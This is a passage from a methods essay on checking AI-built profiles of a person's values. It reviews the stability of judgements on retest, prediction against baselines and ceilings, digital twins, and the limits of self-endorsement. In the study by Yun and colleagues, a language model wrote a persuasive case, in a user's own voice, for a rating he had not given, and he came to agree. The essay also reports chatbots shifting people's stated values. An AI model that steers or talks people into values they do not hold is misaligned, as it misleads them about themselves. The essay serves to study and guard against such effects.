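Keswani and colleagues, a team with most of the same members, repeated the design with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. The pairs now had eight features, and the repeated pairs varied in how many of these conflicted. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often when nearly every feature favoured one patient. Answers were again less stable when the choice was closer or people took longer to decide. They were also less stable among people who considered more features.

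The larger sample strengthens the main finding, but the percentages need the same correction as before. These participants saw each repeated pair only six to ten times, and someone who answered by flipping a coin would score about 66 per cent over six repeats. The least consistent pairs, at 80 per cent, were therefore slightly less than halfway between coin-flipping and perfect consistency.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 participants, mostly British, six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others, for example by diverting poisonous gas into a room with one worker instead of five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the decision-maker should do it, and rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 overall, the same figure that Helzer and colleagues had found in 2017. About half the ratings changed,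 and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share of crossings ranged from 8 per cent for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20 per cent for the gas dilemma. The average crossing covered more than half the scale.

The 14 per cent measures how often answers differed between two occasions, while the similar figure for the contested kidney pairs measures how often people departed from their own usual answer. Someone who departs from her usual answer 13 per cent of the time will give different answers on two random occasions about 23 per cent of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87), though the average over a varied group is somewhat lower. The contested kidney choices were therefore less stable than the dilemma ratings when both are measured the same way. The format may explain part of the difference, because the dilemma scale let undecided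 people answer "Neither", while the kidney survey forced them to pick.

An earlier comparison by Rehren, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about dilemmas with five lives at stake were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires made up of general moral statements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if a study used a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, about one participant in seven would get a different label a week later.

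### Noise, indifference or a change of mind

Suppose Ruth picks the plain message in March and the comforting one in April. She may have been distracted, may find the two equally good, or may have changed her mind. An assistant should average out distraction, treat either message as acceptable if she is indifferent, and update her profile if her view has changed. Telling these cases apart takes a better design than a single repeat.

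Slips of attention should affect easy and contested pairs alike. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual choice about 1 per cent of the time on easy pairs and 13 per cent on contested pairs, so slips can explain very little of the inconsistency on contested pairs.

People who are nearly indifferent between two options often switch answers when asked again, and a fitted profile predicts how often. Ruth's weights gave her a 45 per cent chance of picking message A in one of the pairs. If those weights never changed, her answers on two occasions would match with probability 0.45² + 0.55², or 50.5 per cent. A switch on that pair would therefore not show that her values were unstable. The right test compares her observed agreement with the agreement her weights imply, pair by pair, and only a shortfall needs another explanation.

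Someone who switches on a close call may be torn rather than indifferent. To find out which, the developer can add a "no preference" option or ask Ruth how sure she is. The difference matters more when the choice affects someone else. Boerstler and colleagues note that even if a decision-maker is indifferent between two patients, the patients still care who is chosen.

Real change takes time to appear, whereas noise and indifference cause inconsistency immediately. If Ruth matches herself on 82 per cent of pairs after an hour and 82 per cent after three months, there is no sign of change. If the later figure is 70 per cent, something has probably changed. Keswani and colleagues checked for this by using a version of kappa to compare the predictions of models fitted to two sessions. Longer gaps between sessions were only weakly associated with lower agreement (correlation −0.12). So over a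 few days, most of the inconsistency was there from the start.

The order of the answers also helps distinguish a change of mind from random answering. A person who changes her mind switches once and keeps her new answer. Someone who answers by flipping a coin on ten occasions will switch exactly once only 18 times in 1,024. A single switch halfway through a series is therefore strong evidence of a change of mind, unless the developer searched through many pairs to find it.

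Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought their participants back for a third week to look for this pattern, and 241 gave usable answers. If people had changed their minds for a reason, the new judgements should have lasted. But the odds of crossing the midpoint in the third week were about five times as high for judgements that had crossed it between the first two weeks as for the others. The researchers also asked whether people had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking it over or discussing it. Those who said they had accounted for only 19 per cent of the original crossings. Measures of open-mindedness and reflectiveness hardly predicted who would switch.

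This is fairly good evidence that most of the changes were not reasoned, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that people often don't know why their judgements change and that one of the short personality scales was unreliable. They suggest a more direct test, in which participants read arguments against their own judgements between sessions.

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into types by splitting them at the median on two measures: how often they repeated their answers, and how similar their fitted models stayed from session to session.

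- 147 people were steady on both. Over the sessions they relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them.
- 55 gave unsteady answers while their models stayed much the same. They weighed many features each time, so more of their decisions may have been close calls.
- 49 repeated their answers but their models shifted, mostly by narrowing to fewer features.
- 153 were unsteady on both. The importance they gave to different features changed substantially from session to session.

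In the last group, models trained on one session got worse at predicting people's choices as more questions went by, in three of four comparisons. Noise alone would have made the models inaccurate from the start but not progressively worse, so some of these people's preferences probably did drift. But median splits put about half the sample on each side however stable people are, so the sizes of the groups don't show how common each type is.

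The narrowing to fewer features is harder to interpret. People may get tired and fall back on one consideration to save effort, which would make their early answers the better guide to what they value. They may also be working out what they think as they go, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right for an individual. The developer has to ask people why they answered differently. For example, the developer could show Ruth both of her answers and ask whether either was a mistake.

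### Steady answers that measure the wrong thing

A high stability score can come from memory. If Ruth recognises a pair of messages and recalls what she picked, she can repeat the answer without consulting her values. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two weeks to 0.74 between the second and third. People may have been settling on a view, or recalling more of what they had said. New pairs with the same trade-offs as the old ones help distinguish these explanations, because Ruth has no earlier answers to them to remember.

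Rehearsed phrases are a deeper problem. Ruth may have told her staff for years that she "always wants it straight". If a questionnaire asks whether she values candour, she will give the same answer in March, April and next year. The phrase could be true or just part of how she likes to present herself, and she would repeat it in either case. Parallel items won't help much, because she can answer all of them with the same phrase. A better check is to see whether she still wants candour in particular messages, including one about her own bakery running out of money.

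Taking a shortcut in a choice task also makes answers more stable. A tired participant who always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents will be nearly perfectly stable on pairs where the number of dependents differs, and the model fitted to those answers will look very consistent. The most stable group in Keswani and colleagues' study was also the one that increasingly relied on a single feature. If fatigue was the reason, their stability came partly from ignoring things they cared about.

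### When the conversation itself moves the answer

With chatbot-based methods, talking to the chatbot may also shift the values it is supposed to record. Rahman and colleagues tested whether an ordinary conversation could do this. They gave 200 American adults three dilemmas each, one at a time, all taken from real requests for advice. One was about a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked the city where the couple lived. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then completed one of three questionnaire blocks.

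The procedure differed between groups only at the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed that dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots' instructions named no values and prohibited recommendations. A fourth group of 50 instead read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

After the conversation, people's scores moved towards personal focus, which combines openness to change with self-enhancement, and away from social focus. Compared with the group that only read, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Nearly all of it came from higher self-enhancement scores, and the three chatbots moved people in much the same direction. By the next dilemma, which involved no chatbot, the differences from the comparison group had almost disappeared. How much people liked the chatbot didn't significantly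 predict how far they shifted, so a participant's good opinion of the conversation doesn't show that their answers were unaffected.

In this experiment, the chatbots helped people think about somebody else's dilemma rather than interviewing them about their own values, so the size of the effect in a values interview is unknown. The researchers chose dilemmas that set personal against social interests, which may have made that particular shift easier to produce. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the text, and the design can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of extra time to think.

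Even so, it exposes a weakness in the stability test when both sittings use the same chatbot. If each interview shifted Ruth's answers by about the same amount in the same direction, and the effect faded within the hour, her March and April profiles would match. The method would then pass, although neither profile described how she chooses on an ordinary day at the bakery. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, independently of it, or again after a delay. For Ruth, the developer could give her the questionnaire a day before the interview, right after it and a week later. If only the scores from right after the interview differ from the rest, the interview shifted her answers.

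## Testing whether the profile predicts choices

Even if Ruth's weights are much the same in March and April, and nothing suggests that the survey itself changed them, they may not help the assistant when it next has bad news for her. The prediction test checks for this failure by using the profile to predict held-out choices, which are those not used to build it.

### Running the test

1. Build Ruth's profile and freeze it.
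2. Wait.
3. Give her new choices and record what she picks.
4. Predict each of those choices from the profile alone, without seeing her answers.
5. Compare the share of correct predictions with a baseline, the score that someone could reach knowing nothing about Ruth, and with the retest ceiling, the accuracy with which her own earlier answers predict her later ones.

The last step means that Ruth has to answer the held-out questions twice.

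The choices have to be new because a model fitted to Ruth's answers picks up her slips as well as her values. With enough features, it could reproduce all 60 of her March answers and still predict her April choices badly.

The wait matters because if Ruth does the interview and answers the questions on the same afternoon, her mood and whatever the interviewer happened to bring up can affect both. The interview may also shift her answers briefly, as the chatbots did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. A same-day test can therefore confirm a profile that describes Ruth only on that day. After a long gap, though, a real change of mind will look like a wrong prediction, so the developer should measure the ceiling over a similar gap.

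The held-out choices should cover the whole scope of the target claim. For a claim about messages on the bakery's finances, new finance messages are enough. If the developer claims that Ruth values candour in general, the choices should also include, say, a doctor's letter and a friend's opinion of her new loaf. Answers can change when a problem moves to a new setting. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) moved the structure of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, to a more familiar context. People's judgements in the standard scenario depended on the role of the person deciding, and this effect reversed in the familiar one. If Ruth's profile predicts her choices about finance messages but not about doctors' letters, the claim was probably too broad, though the profile may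 still be good enough for finance messages.

When a language model predicts Ruth's choices from her profile, it also draws on what it learned in training about what people usually choose. It will get many of her answers right because most bakers would give them. The developer should run the same model again without the profile, and credit the profile only with the difference in accuracy.

### Scoring against a baseline and a ceiling

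Suppose each held-out question offers Ruth four versions of a message, and the profile predicts her pick 60 per cent of the time. The version most popular with other bakers matches her pick 41 per cent of the time. When Ruth answers the same questions again later, she makes the same pick 80 per cent of the time.

Researchers often divide the accuracy by the ceiling, which here gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. It is tempting to read this as three quarters of everything predictable about Ruth. But the majority answer, which contains no information about her at all, gets 0.41 / 0.80 = 0.51 by the same method. A more informative figure is the share of the possible gain:

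(accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (0.60 − 0.41) / (0.80 − 0.41) = 0.19 / 0.39 = 0.49

This share is 0 if the profile does no better than the majority answer, 1 if it predicts Ruth's choices as well as her own earlier answers do, and negative if it does worse than the majority answer. It is also noisy. With 100 held-out choices, the standard error of the 60 per cent accuracy is about five points, and one standard error either way moves the share from 0.36 to 0.61. If the ceiling were 0.45, a two-point change in accuracy would move the share by 0.5. Developers should publish the accuracy, baseline and ceiling along with the share, so that readers can see how much the profile could have improved on the baseline.

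The result depends on the choice of baseline. Random guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, and the same profile would achieve 0.64 of the possible gain over that. The majority answer and a language model with no profile are usually harder to beat. Another useful comparison is a model that knows only Ruth's age, sex and income. This isn't strictly a baseline, since it uses facts about her, but a profile from a long interview should at least predict her choices better than a form that takes a minute to fill in.

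A profile can score above the retest ceiling, so a share slightly above 1 is possible. Ruth's 10 per cent slip rate made her two sets of answers agree only 82 per cent of the time. A profile that stated her preference correctly on every pair would match 90 per cent of her answers, because only one set of slips can cause mismatches.

Rating scales need extra care, because researchers often give credit for near misses. One common score divides the size of the error by the range of the scale and subtracts the result from 1, so predicting 6 when the answer was 5 scores 0.83 on a seven-point scale. Someone who always guesses the midpoint will score 0.71 on average if the real answers are spread evenly.

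### What a one-hour interview predicted

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, ran most of this procedure on value-laden decisions. A chatbot interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions on subjects such as fears, compromises and life stories, then three to five follow-ups that drew on the person's own words, and wrote a summary. Participants then answered 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer. Most offered three or four courses of action, seven used a five-point scale and one asked for a ranking. GPT-5 predicted each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

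| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.400 |
| Ten core questions and answers | 0.395 |
| Interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| Same model, no information about the person | 0.392 |
| Majority answer of the other participants | 0.407 |

Predictions from the full transcript were less than one percentage point more accurate than predictions from no information, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.4 points worse to 4.1 points better. They were slightly less accurate than the majority answer. The study recruited people in two waves, and the transcript did worse than no information in the first (0.399 against 0.427) but better in the second (0.402 against 0.365). Tailoring the follow-up questions didn't help either. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-ups, accuracy was 0.402 with the tailored questions and 0.394 with the fixed ones.

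To find out where the information got lost, Su and colleagues had a different language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. For 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. For example, Ruth might tell an interviewer that she hates letting people down. If she later has to choose between finishing a wedding cake and visiting a sick friend, that remark supports both options. In the other cases, GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage, failed to combine several passages or drawn the wrong inference.

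An auditor who knows the right answer may be swayed by hindsight, so the researchers added a blind audit in which the model saw only the transcripts and the questions. It found relevant material in 52 per cent of cases, but found an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only 9 of 782. Where there was relevant material, the option it supported was the person's actual choice 35 per cent of the time, whereas the majority answer was right in 48 per cent of the same cases. A second model from another company reached similar conclusions, but no human checked the labels.

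The transcripts did contain some information about personality. GPT-5 made two guesses at each person's type in Myers–Briggs, a popular scheme with 16 personality types. One of the guesses matched the person's reported type for 33 per cent of people when the model had only the core answers, and for 54 per cent when it also had the follow-ups. Two random guesses would match a single reported type 12.5 per cent of the time. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits rather than the policies by which people decide particular cases. The evidence about traits is weaker than the evidence about policies, because the sample was small and the follow-ups made almost no difference to predictions of the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists use more often (0.604 with the core answers, 0.617 with the full transcript).

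Participants in the study answered the dilemmas right after the interview, without a wait, so the interview may have primed them. But people who have just spent an hour describing themselves are, if anything, more likely to answer in line with what they said, so a delay probably wouldn't have improved the result.

The missing retest is a bigger problem. Nobody answered the dilemmas a second time, so we don't know the ceiling, meaning the highest accuracy any prediction could have reached. If the ceiling was 0.80, even the top of the confidence interval would represent only a tenth of the possible gain over no information. If it was 0.50, the top of the interval would represent 38 per cent of that gain, and the interview could have captured a fair amount without the study detecting it. The ceiling may have been low. Ten of the questions formed five pairs that posed the same trade-off in two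 different scenarios, and participants took the same side on only 33 per cent of pairs. This suggests that the answers depended heavily on the details of each scenario, although it isn't a retest because the wording and setting differed.

### Longer interviews and digital twins

A much larger study had seemed to show that interviews predict people very well. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views on society. A language model then used each transcript to answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The model matched 68.85 per cent of people's answers. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched 81.25 per cent of their own earlier answers. Dividing the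 first percentage by the second gives the study's headline score of 0.85. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same measure.

A later version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, reports revised accuracies of 60.4 per cent with demographic facts, 69.4 per cent with the interview and 79.5 per cent for the retest. The interview therefore achieved (69.4 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or 0.47, of the possible gain over the demographic facts. Adding each person's survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8 per cent and the share to 0.65. These shares may be slightly too high. In the original design, at least, the model predicted people's first set of answers, while the retest compared that set with one given two weeks later, so any change in their answers over the two weeks lowered the retest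 figure but not the model's score.

That is still a large gain, and Su and colleagues found almost none. The difference is probably due in part to what each team asked the model to predict. The survey covers attitudes to subjects such as race and public policy, and an interview that asks for people's views on race and policing will reveal a lot about those attitudes. Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. Neither interviews nor surveys predicted these choices better than demographic facts did. In both studies, interviews helped predict how people describe themselves but added little or nothing to predictions of what they would choose.

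The same question has come up with digital twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, describe a digital twin as a model built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans. Their twins reached about 72 per cent accuracy on held-out questions, which is 0.88 of the participants' own retest accuracy of 81.72 per cent. But the researchers didn't compare the twins with a model given only demographic facts.

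Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. On an accuracy measure that gave partial credit for near misses, twins built from all of a person's earlier answers scored 0.748. Twins built from 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

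Peng and colleagues report no ceiling for the new questions in these comparisons. If the ceiling from *Twin-2K-500* applied, the full twins would get a ratio of 0.92 and the model given no information about the person would get 0.90. The full twins would then have achieved only 17 per cent of the possible gain over that model.

Correlations suggest that the extra answers used for the full twins did help to tell people apart. For each outcome, the researchers checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation for the full twins was weak, at 0.20, but it was higher than the 0.15 for the demographic twins and the 0.08 for the model with no information.

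Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, and Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the correlations were calculated. Park's team calculated a separate correlation for each person, comparing predictions with answers across questions. Suppose nearly every baker gives a high rating to "tell me if I'm losing money" and a low one to "send me jokes". A prediction that copied the average baker would correlate strongly with Ruth's ratings, even though it contained nothing specific to Ruth. To find out whether a profile distinguishes her from other people, the developer has to compare people on the same question.

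Peng and colleagues also warn that a language model may have already learned the usual results of well-known surveys and experiments from its training data. Using new questions avoids this problem.

### Asking about the decision itself

Another way to improve predictions is to ask about the decisions the profile has to predict. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes on one of three narrow subjects: which online articles they would like to read, which email addresses a web form should accept, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The 388 participants then judged held-out cases on the same subject. The score was the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model put the chance of a "yes" at 80 per cent, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they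 said no.

On both the articles and the stolen bread, the model's predictions were significantly better after questioning people than before any interaction. But some participants had only written a paragraph about their preferences, and on the moral question about the bread, predictions based on the chatbot's questioning were not statistically significantly better than those based on these paragraphs. Much of the benefit on that question may come from asking people about the subject at all, with or without a chatbot.

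Five minutes of questions about stolen bread seem to reveal more about a person's judgements on that topic than an hour of questions about their life reveals about their judgements on 25 assorted dilemmas. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and scores, and Li and colleagues compared their results with the model's prior guess rather than with the majority answer. Su and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend short scenarios that mirror the target decisions and ask about past behaviour. Their own fixed follow-up questions partly followed this advice by asking about a forced compromise and a broken rule, but didn't improve accuracy. Narrow questions also limit what a profile can show. For example, a profile made from questions about the bakery's cash flow can't support a claim about candour in general.

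Even on a narrow subject, what people say in advance can differ from what they choose. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

These participants also judged the held-out cases straight after the questioning, so the chatbot may have influenced their answers. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing their share of "yes" answers with that of people who had only written a paragraph, and saw no difference. But the share would also have stayed the same if the chatbot had pushed as many people towards "yes" as towards "no".

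### Separating a value from what came with it

A profile can predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose that in all of Ruth's March pairs the plainer message was also the shorter one, by the same number of steps *d*. If *w*₁ is her weight for plainness and *w*₃ her weight for brevity, the model becomes:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁d + w₃d = (w₁ + w₃)d

Her choices reveal only the sum of her weights on plainness and brevity. The 0.8 that the developer labelled "plainness" could be all plainness, all brevity or any mixture. More pairs like these won't help, since every split predicts the same choices. The developer needs pairs that set a long, plain message against a short, gentle one.

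Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a whole test on this idea. They give the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that noticed only the specialty would recommend the wrong doctors. In the benchmark, a language model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user in which a value and a surface feature always go together. It then has to predict a choice that pulls them apart:

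| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks option 1) | Avoids harm, formal language | Promotes justice, informal language |
| Test | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

In the test, predicting option 1 means following the value, and predicting option 2 means following the style. Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference, and explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33 per cent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

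The models weren't obviously wrong, because the value and the style explained the examples equally well and the examples gave no reason to prefer the value. People in a validation study predicted the option that matched the user's value 91 per cent of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the option that matches the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

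Ruth's developer can use the design without settling that dispute, because Ruth is a real person and can make the test choices herself. If she picks the long, plain message over the short, gentle one, brevity can't fully explain her preference for plain messages. The developer should list every feature that accompanied plainness in the original pairs, such as brevity, exact figures or a brisk tone, and include held-out pairs that separate each feature from plainness.

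### Imaginary and real choices

Most of these held-out choices were imaginary. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether answers to imaginary dilemmas predict a real decision. Participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to shock a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but they didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision. People who only imagined the mice were also about twice as likely to let the five be shocked as people who faced the real choice.

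This is a strong reason not to validate a profile with imaginary choices alone. But each person made only one real decision, and a single yes-or-no choice is a noisy measure of anyone's values. The labels attached to such dilemmas are also disputed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises classifying "do something" answers as utilitarian and "do nothing" answers as deontological, because this assumes a theory of moral judgement that has only weak evidence behind it. If a dilemma score doesn't measure the value it is named after, we learn little about that value when the score fails to predict behaviour.

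Real choices don't provide a reliable standard for checking people's stated values either. Economists who ask people what they would pay for a public good often check the answers against real payments. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* (2016) points out that real payments show many of the same oddities as the surveys. In one experiment, half the participants could pay $2 to keep a lottery ticket, and the others could sell theirs for $2. Exactly half of the first group paid, which suggests that about half the participants thought a ticket was worth at least $2. About half of the second group should then have sold, but 76 per cent refused. The value people placed on a ticket depended on how the experimenters framed the choice, even though the money was real.

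The developer should therefore vary the form of the real choices too. Ruth's assistant has many chances to do this because it regularly delivers news. It could show her two opening lines for the monthly report and let her choose which version to read, provided both versions contain the same figures. The order should change from month to month, because if the gentle version always comes first and she always picks it, she may just be clicking on whatever is at the top.

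### When people choose against their values

The main objection to the test is that people sometimes choose against their own values. At the end of a bad day, Ruth may open the padded version and wish the next morning that she hadn't. A profile that predicted the plain version would lose a point, even though it correctly described what she cares about. *What we say and what we do* cites Bertrand Russell's remark that people have one morality they preach but don't practise, and another they practise but seldom preach. Ashkinaze and colleagues define deep values using a related distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, between what people want in the moment and what they want to want.

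The objection has no force against a choice claim, which covers Ruth's lapses too, but it matters for a considered claim.

A developer can meet the objection by testing the profile only on choices that Ruth stands by. Some time after each choice, the assistant asks whether she would want to choose the same way again, and leaves out the choices she rejects. This removes lapses while keeping behaviour as evidence. If the profile still fails to predict the remaining choices, the developer can no longer blame weakness of will.

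Disowning could become an excuse for every wrong prediction. Suppose the profile predicts 30 of 50 choices correctly, and Ruth would disown one choice in five whether or not the prediction was right. If the developer asks only about the 20 misses, she disowns four of them, and accuracy rises from 60 per cent to 30 / 46, or 65 per cent, even though the predictions are no better. If the developer asks about all 50, she also disowns six of the correctly predicted choices, and accuracy is 24 / 40, still 60 per cent. The developer should therefore ask about every choice, before Ruth sees the profile or the predictions. The developer should also calculate the baseline and the ceiling from the same reduced set of choices, and report accuracy on the full set as well.

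Ruth's answers about which choices she stands by can also be unreliable. She may defend a choice out of pride, or disown it because it turned out badly. And her answers are reflective judgements, much like the one she would make if she read her profile and said whether it was right. So a profile that passes both this filtered test and an endorsement test has passed two checks that partly rely on the same evidence.

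## Testing whether people endorse the result

A more direct check is to show Ruth her profile and ask whether it is right. If she rejects a report claim or a considered claim, that claim is wrong. Her agreement is much weaker evidence, because people accept descriptions of themselves for several reasons besides accuracy. Developers can remove some of those reasons by making the test harder, in four steps.

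1. Ask Ruth whether the profile describes her. This rules out only a profile so wrong that she rejects it on sight.
2. Give her the profile as separate statements, let her change them, and count the changes. This stops one good general impression from carrying the whole profile, and it locates the errors.
3. Show her the profile next to a rival, in the same format and without labels, and ask which is better. This rules out the possibility that any plausible, well-written profile would have pleased her as much.
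4. Hide the profile among other people's and ask her to find it. This is the recognition test, and it rules out a profile that would suit anybody.

The developer should run the line-up before asking Ruth to edit her profile, because once she has edited it she can pick it out from memory. Using different participants for each step is safer still, since even an unlabelled profile looks familiar the second time.

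### Why "yes" is weak evidence

The first step, asking participants whether they endorse the result, is easy to add to a project. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants how well the process had represented them, and WeBuildAI, a project on allocating donated food, showed participants models of their own decisions. But two experiments show that a "yes" can be weak evidence that a method captured someone's values.

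In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave the 39 students in his psychology class a personality test. A week later, he gave each student a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book, and Forer seated the students apart so that they couldn't see each other's copies. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The average rating was 4.26, and 34 students gave it a 4 or a 5. On average, they marked about ten of the 13 statements as true. Psychologists later named this the Barnum effect, and *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the research on it.

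Thirty-eight of the students accepted that they sometimes seriously doubted whether they had made the right decision, and they were probably right. Their mistake was to treat a true statement as evidence that the test had discovered something about them. Forer calls such statements universally valid because they fit nearly everyone, so a person's agreement with them is useless as evidence. Ruth would surely accept "You want people to be honest with you, but you also appreciate tact." So would most other bakers, and the assistant still wouldn't know how to open its March message. Her agreement with "You would rather hear about a cash problem four months early, even if the forecast is shaky" is stronger evidence, because that statement could be false.

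The students' ratings of the test were even less informative than their ratings of the sketch, because they had no significant relationship with the number of statements the students accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. A developer who asks Ruth whether the interview "did a good job" is likewise asking her to rate the method. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more likely to mislead than judgements of separate statements.

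He also found that people misremember what they endorsed. Three weeks after he revealed the trick, he asked 32 of the students to recall their ratings. Sixteen of them had given the sketch a 5, but only eight remembered doing so. The developer should therefore record Ruth's judgement when she makes it.

Forer's students accepted statements that were probably true of them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) got people to accept the opposite of what they had just said. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

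Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page on the clipboard. When participants folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck there, revealing reversed versions of the statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

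Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversals on principles and 50 per cent of those on current issues, counting cases where they only said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53 per cent of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the person's first position. Participants caught somewhat more reversals when they held a strong view, but they still missed nearly a third when their original rating had been at the end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong caught no more reversals than others.

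Hall and colleagues doubt that the participants simply had no real views, because the issues were prominent in Swedish public debate and the ratings were far from neutral. Even so, participants found reasons for answers they mistakenly believed were their own. A message such as "Based on your answers, you prefer a gentle start" would likewise tell Ruth that the profile came from her own answers. If a software error had swapped her weights for plainness and comfort, she might sincerely explain why comfort matters so much to her. The developer should therefore ask for her judgement before telling her where the profile came from, and shouldn't count a good explanation as extra evidence that the profile is right.

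Ruth may be harder to fool than a passerby because she deals with the bakery's finances every day. Politically active participants were more likely to notice a reversal on the spot when it concerned a current issue than when it concerned a general principle, which suggests that involvement with a subject helps people notice reversals.

A language model can also write a persuasive case for a wrong profile. In the study by Yun and colleagues, one participant had rated the importance of his country's security and stability at 5 out of 6. The model gave it a 2 and explained, in his voice, that he didn't really think about it. The subject had simply never come up in his chats. After reading the explanation, he began to agree with it. To catch this effect, the developer can show Ruth the bare statements first, record her answers, and only then show the reasoning. If she then changes an answer,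 the developer has to find out whether the reasoning reminded her of something or just persuaded her.

Flattery can also lead people to endorse values they don't hold. Forer observed that people readily recognise traits in themselves when doing so is not to their disadvantage. If Ruth is told that she has "the courage to face hard truths", she has a reason to agree even if she doesn't want to hear bad news plainly. It helps to state what she would have to give up for each value. She is less likely to agree out of vanity with "You would accept a message that spoils your weekend if it gave you two more weeks to act".

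### Counting edits and looking for gaps

When Ruth edits her profile, she has to judge each statement separately. The number of edits is a crude score, because changing "always" to "usually" rarely affects what the assistant does, while swapping the order of plainness and comfort would change most of its messages. It is better to count only the edits that would have changed what the assistant did.

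If Ruth leaves a statement unchanged, it may be right, or she may have skimmed it. The developer can estimate how many errors she misses by planting a few in the profile, for example by reversing answers that she gave consistently on two occasions. Suppose she catches three of four planted errors and also corrects three statements that were not planted. If she notices real errors at the same rate, the profile originally contained about 3 / 0.75 = 4 of them, so about one remains. Four planted errors give only a rough estimate, and it probably understates how many real errors she missed, because a complete reversal is easier to spot than a subtle mistake. After the test, the developer must tell Ruth about the planted errors and remove them, or the assistant might act on them.

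Editing exposes errors better than it exposes omissions. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for a decision, then showed them a longer list and asked which of those objectives mattered to them. Participants had left out nearly half the objectives they later marked as relevant, and they rated the missing ones about as important as the ones they had listed.

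This is a serious problem for interviews, because a profile built from what Ruth volunteers could be entirely accurate and still leave out much of what she cares about. It also suggests a test of completeness. After Ruth edits her profile, the developer shows her a list of considerations collected from other bakery owners, such as how early the news comes, whether it includes exact figures, whether it proposes a next step, and whether her staff can see it. She marks the ones that matter to her. With this list, the developer would see at once that her message pairs had left out timing.

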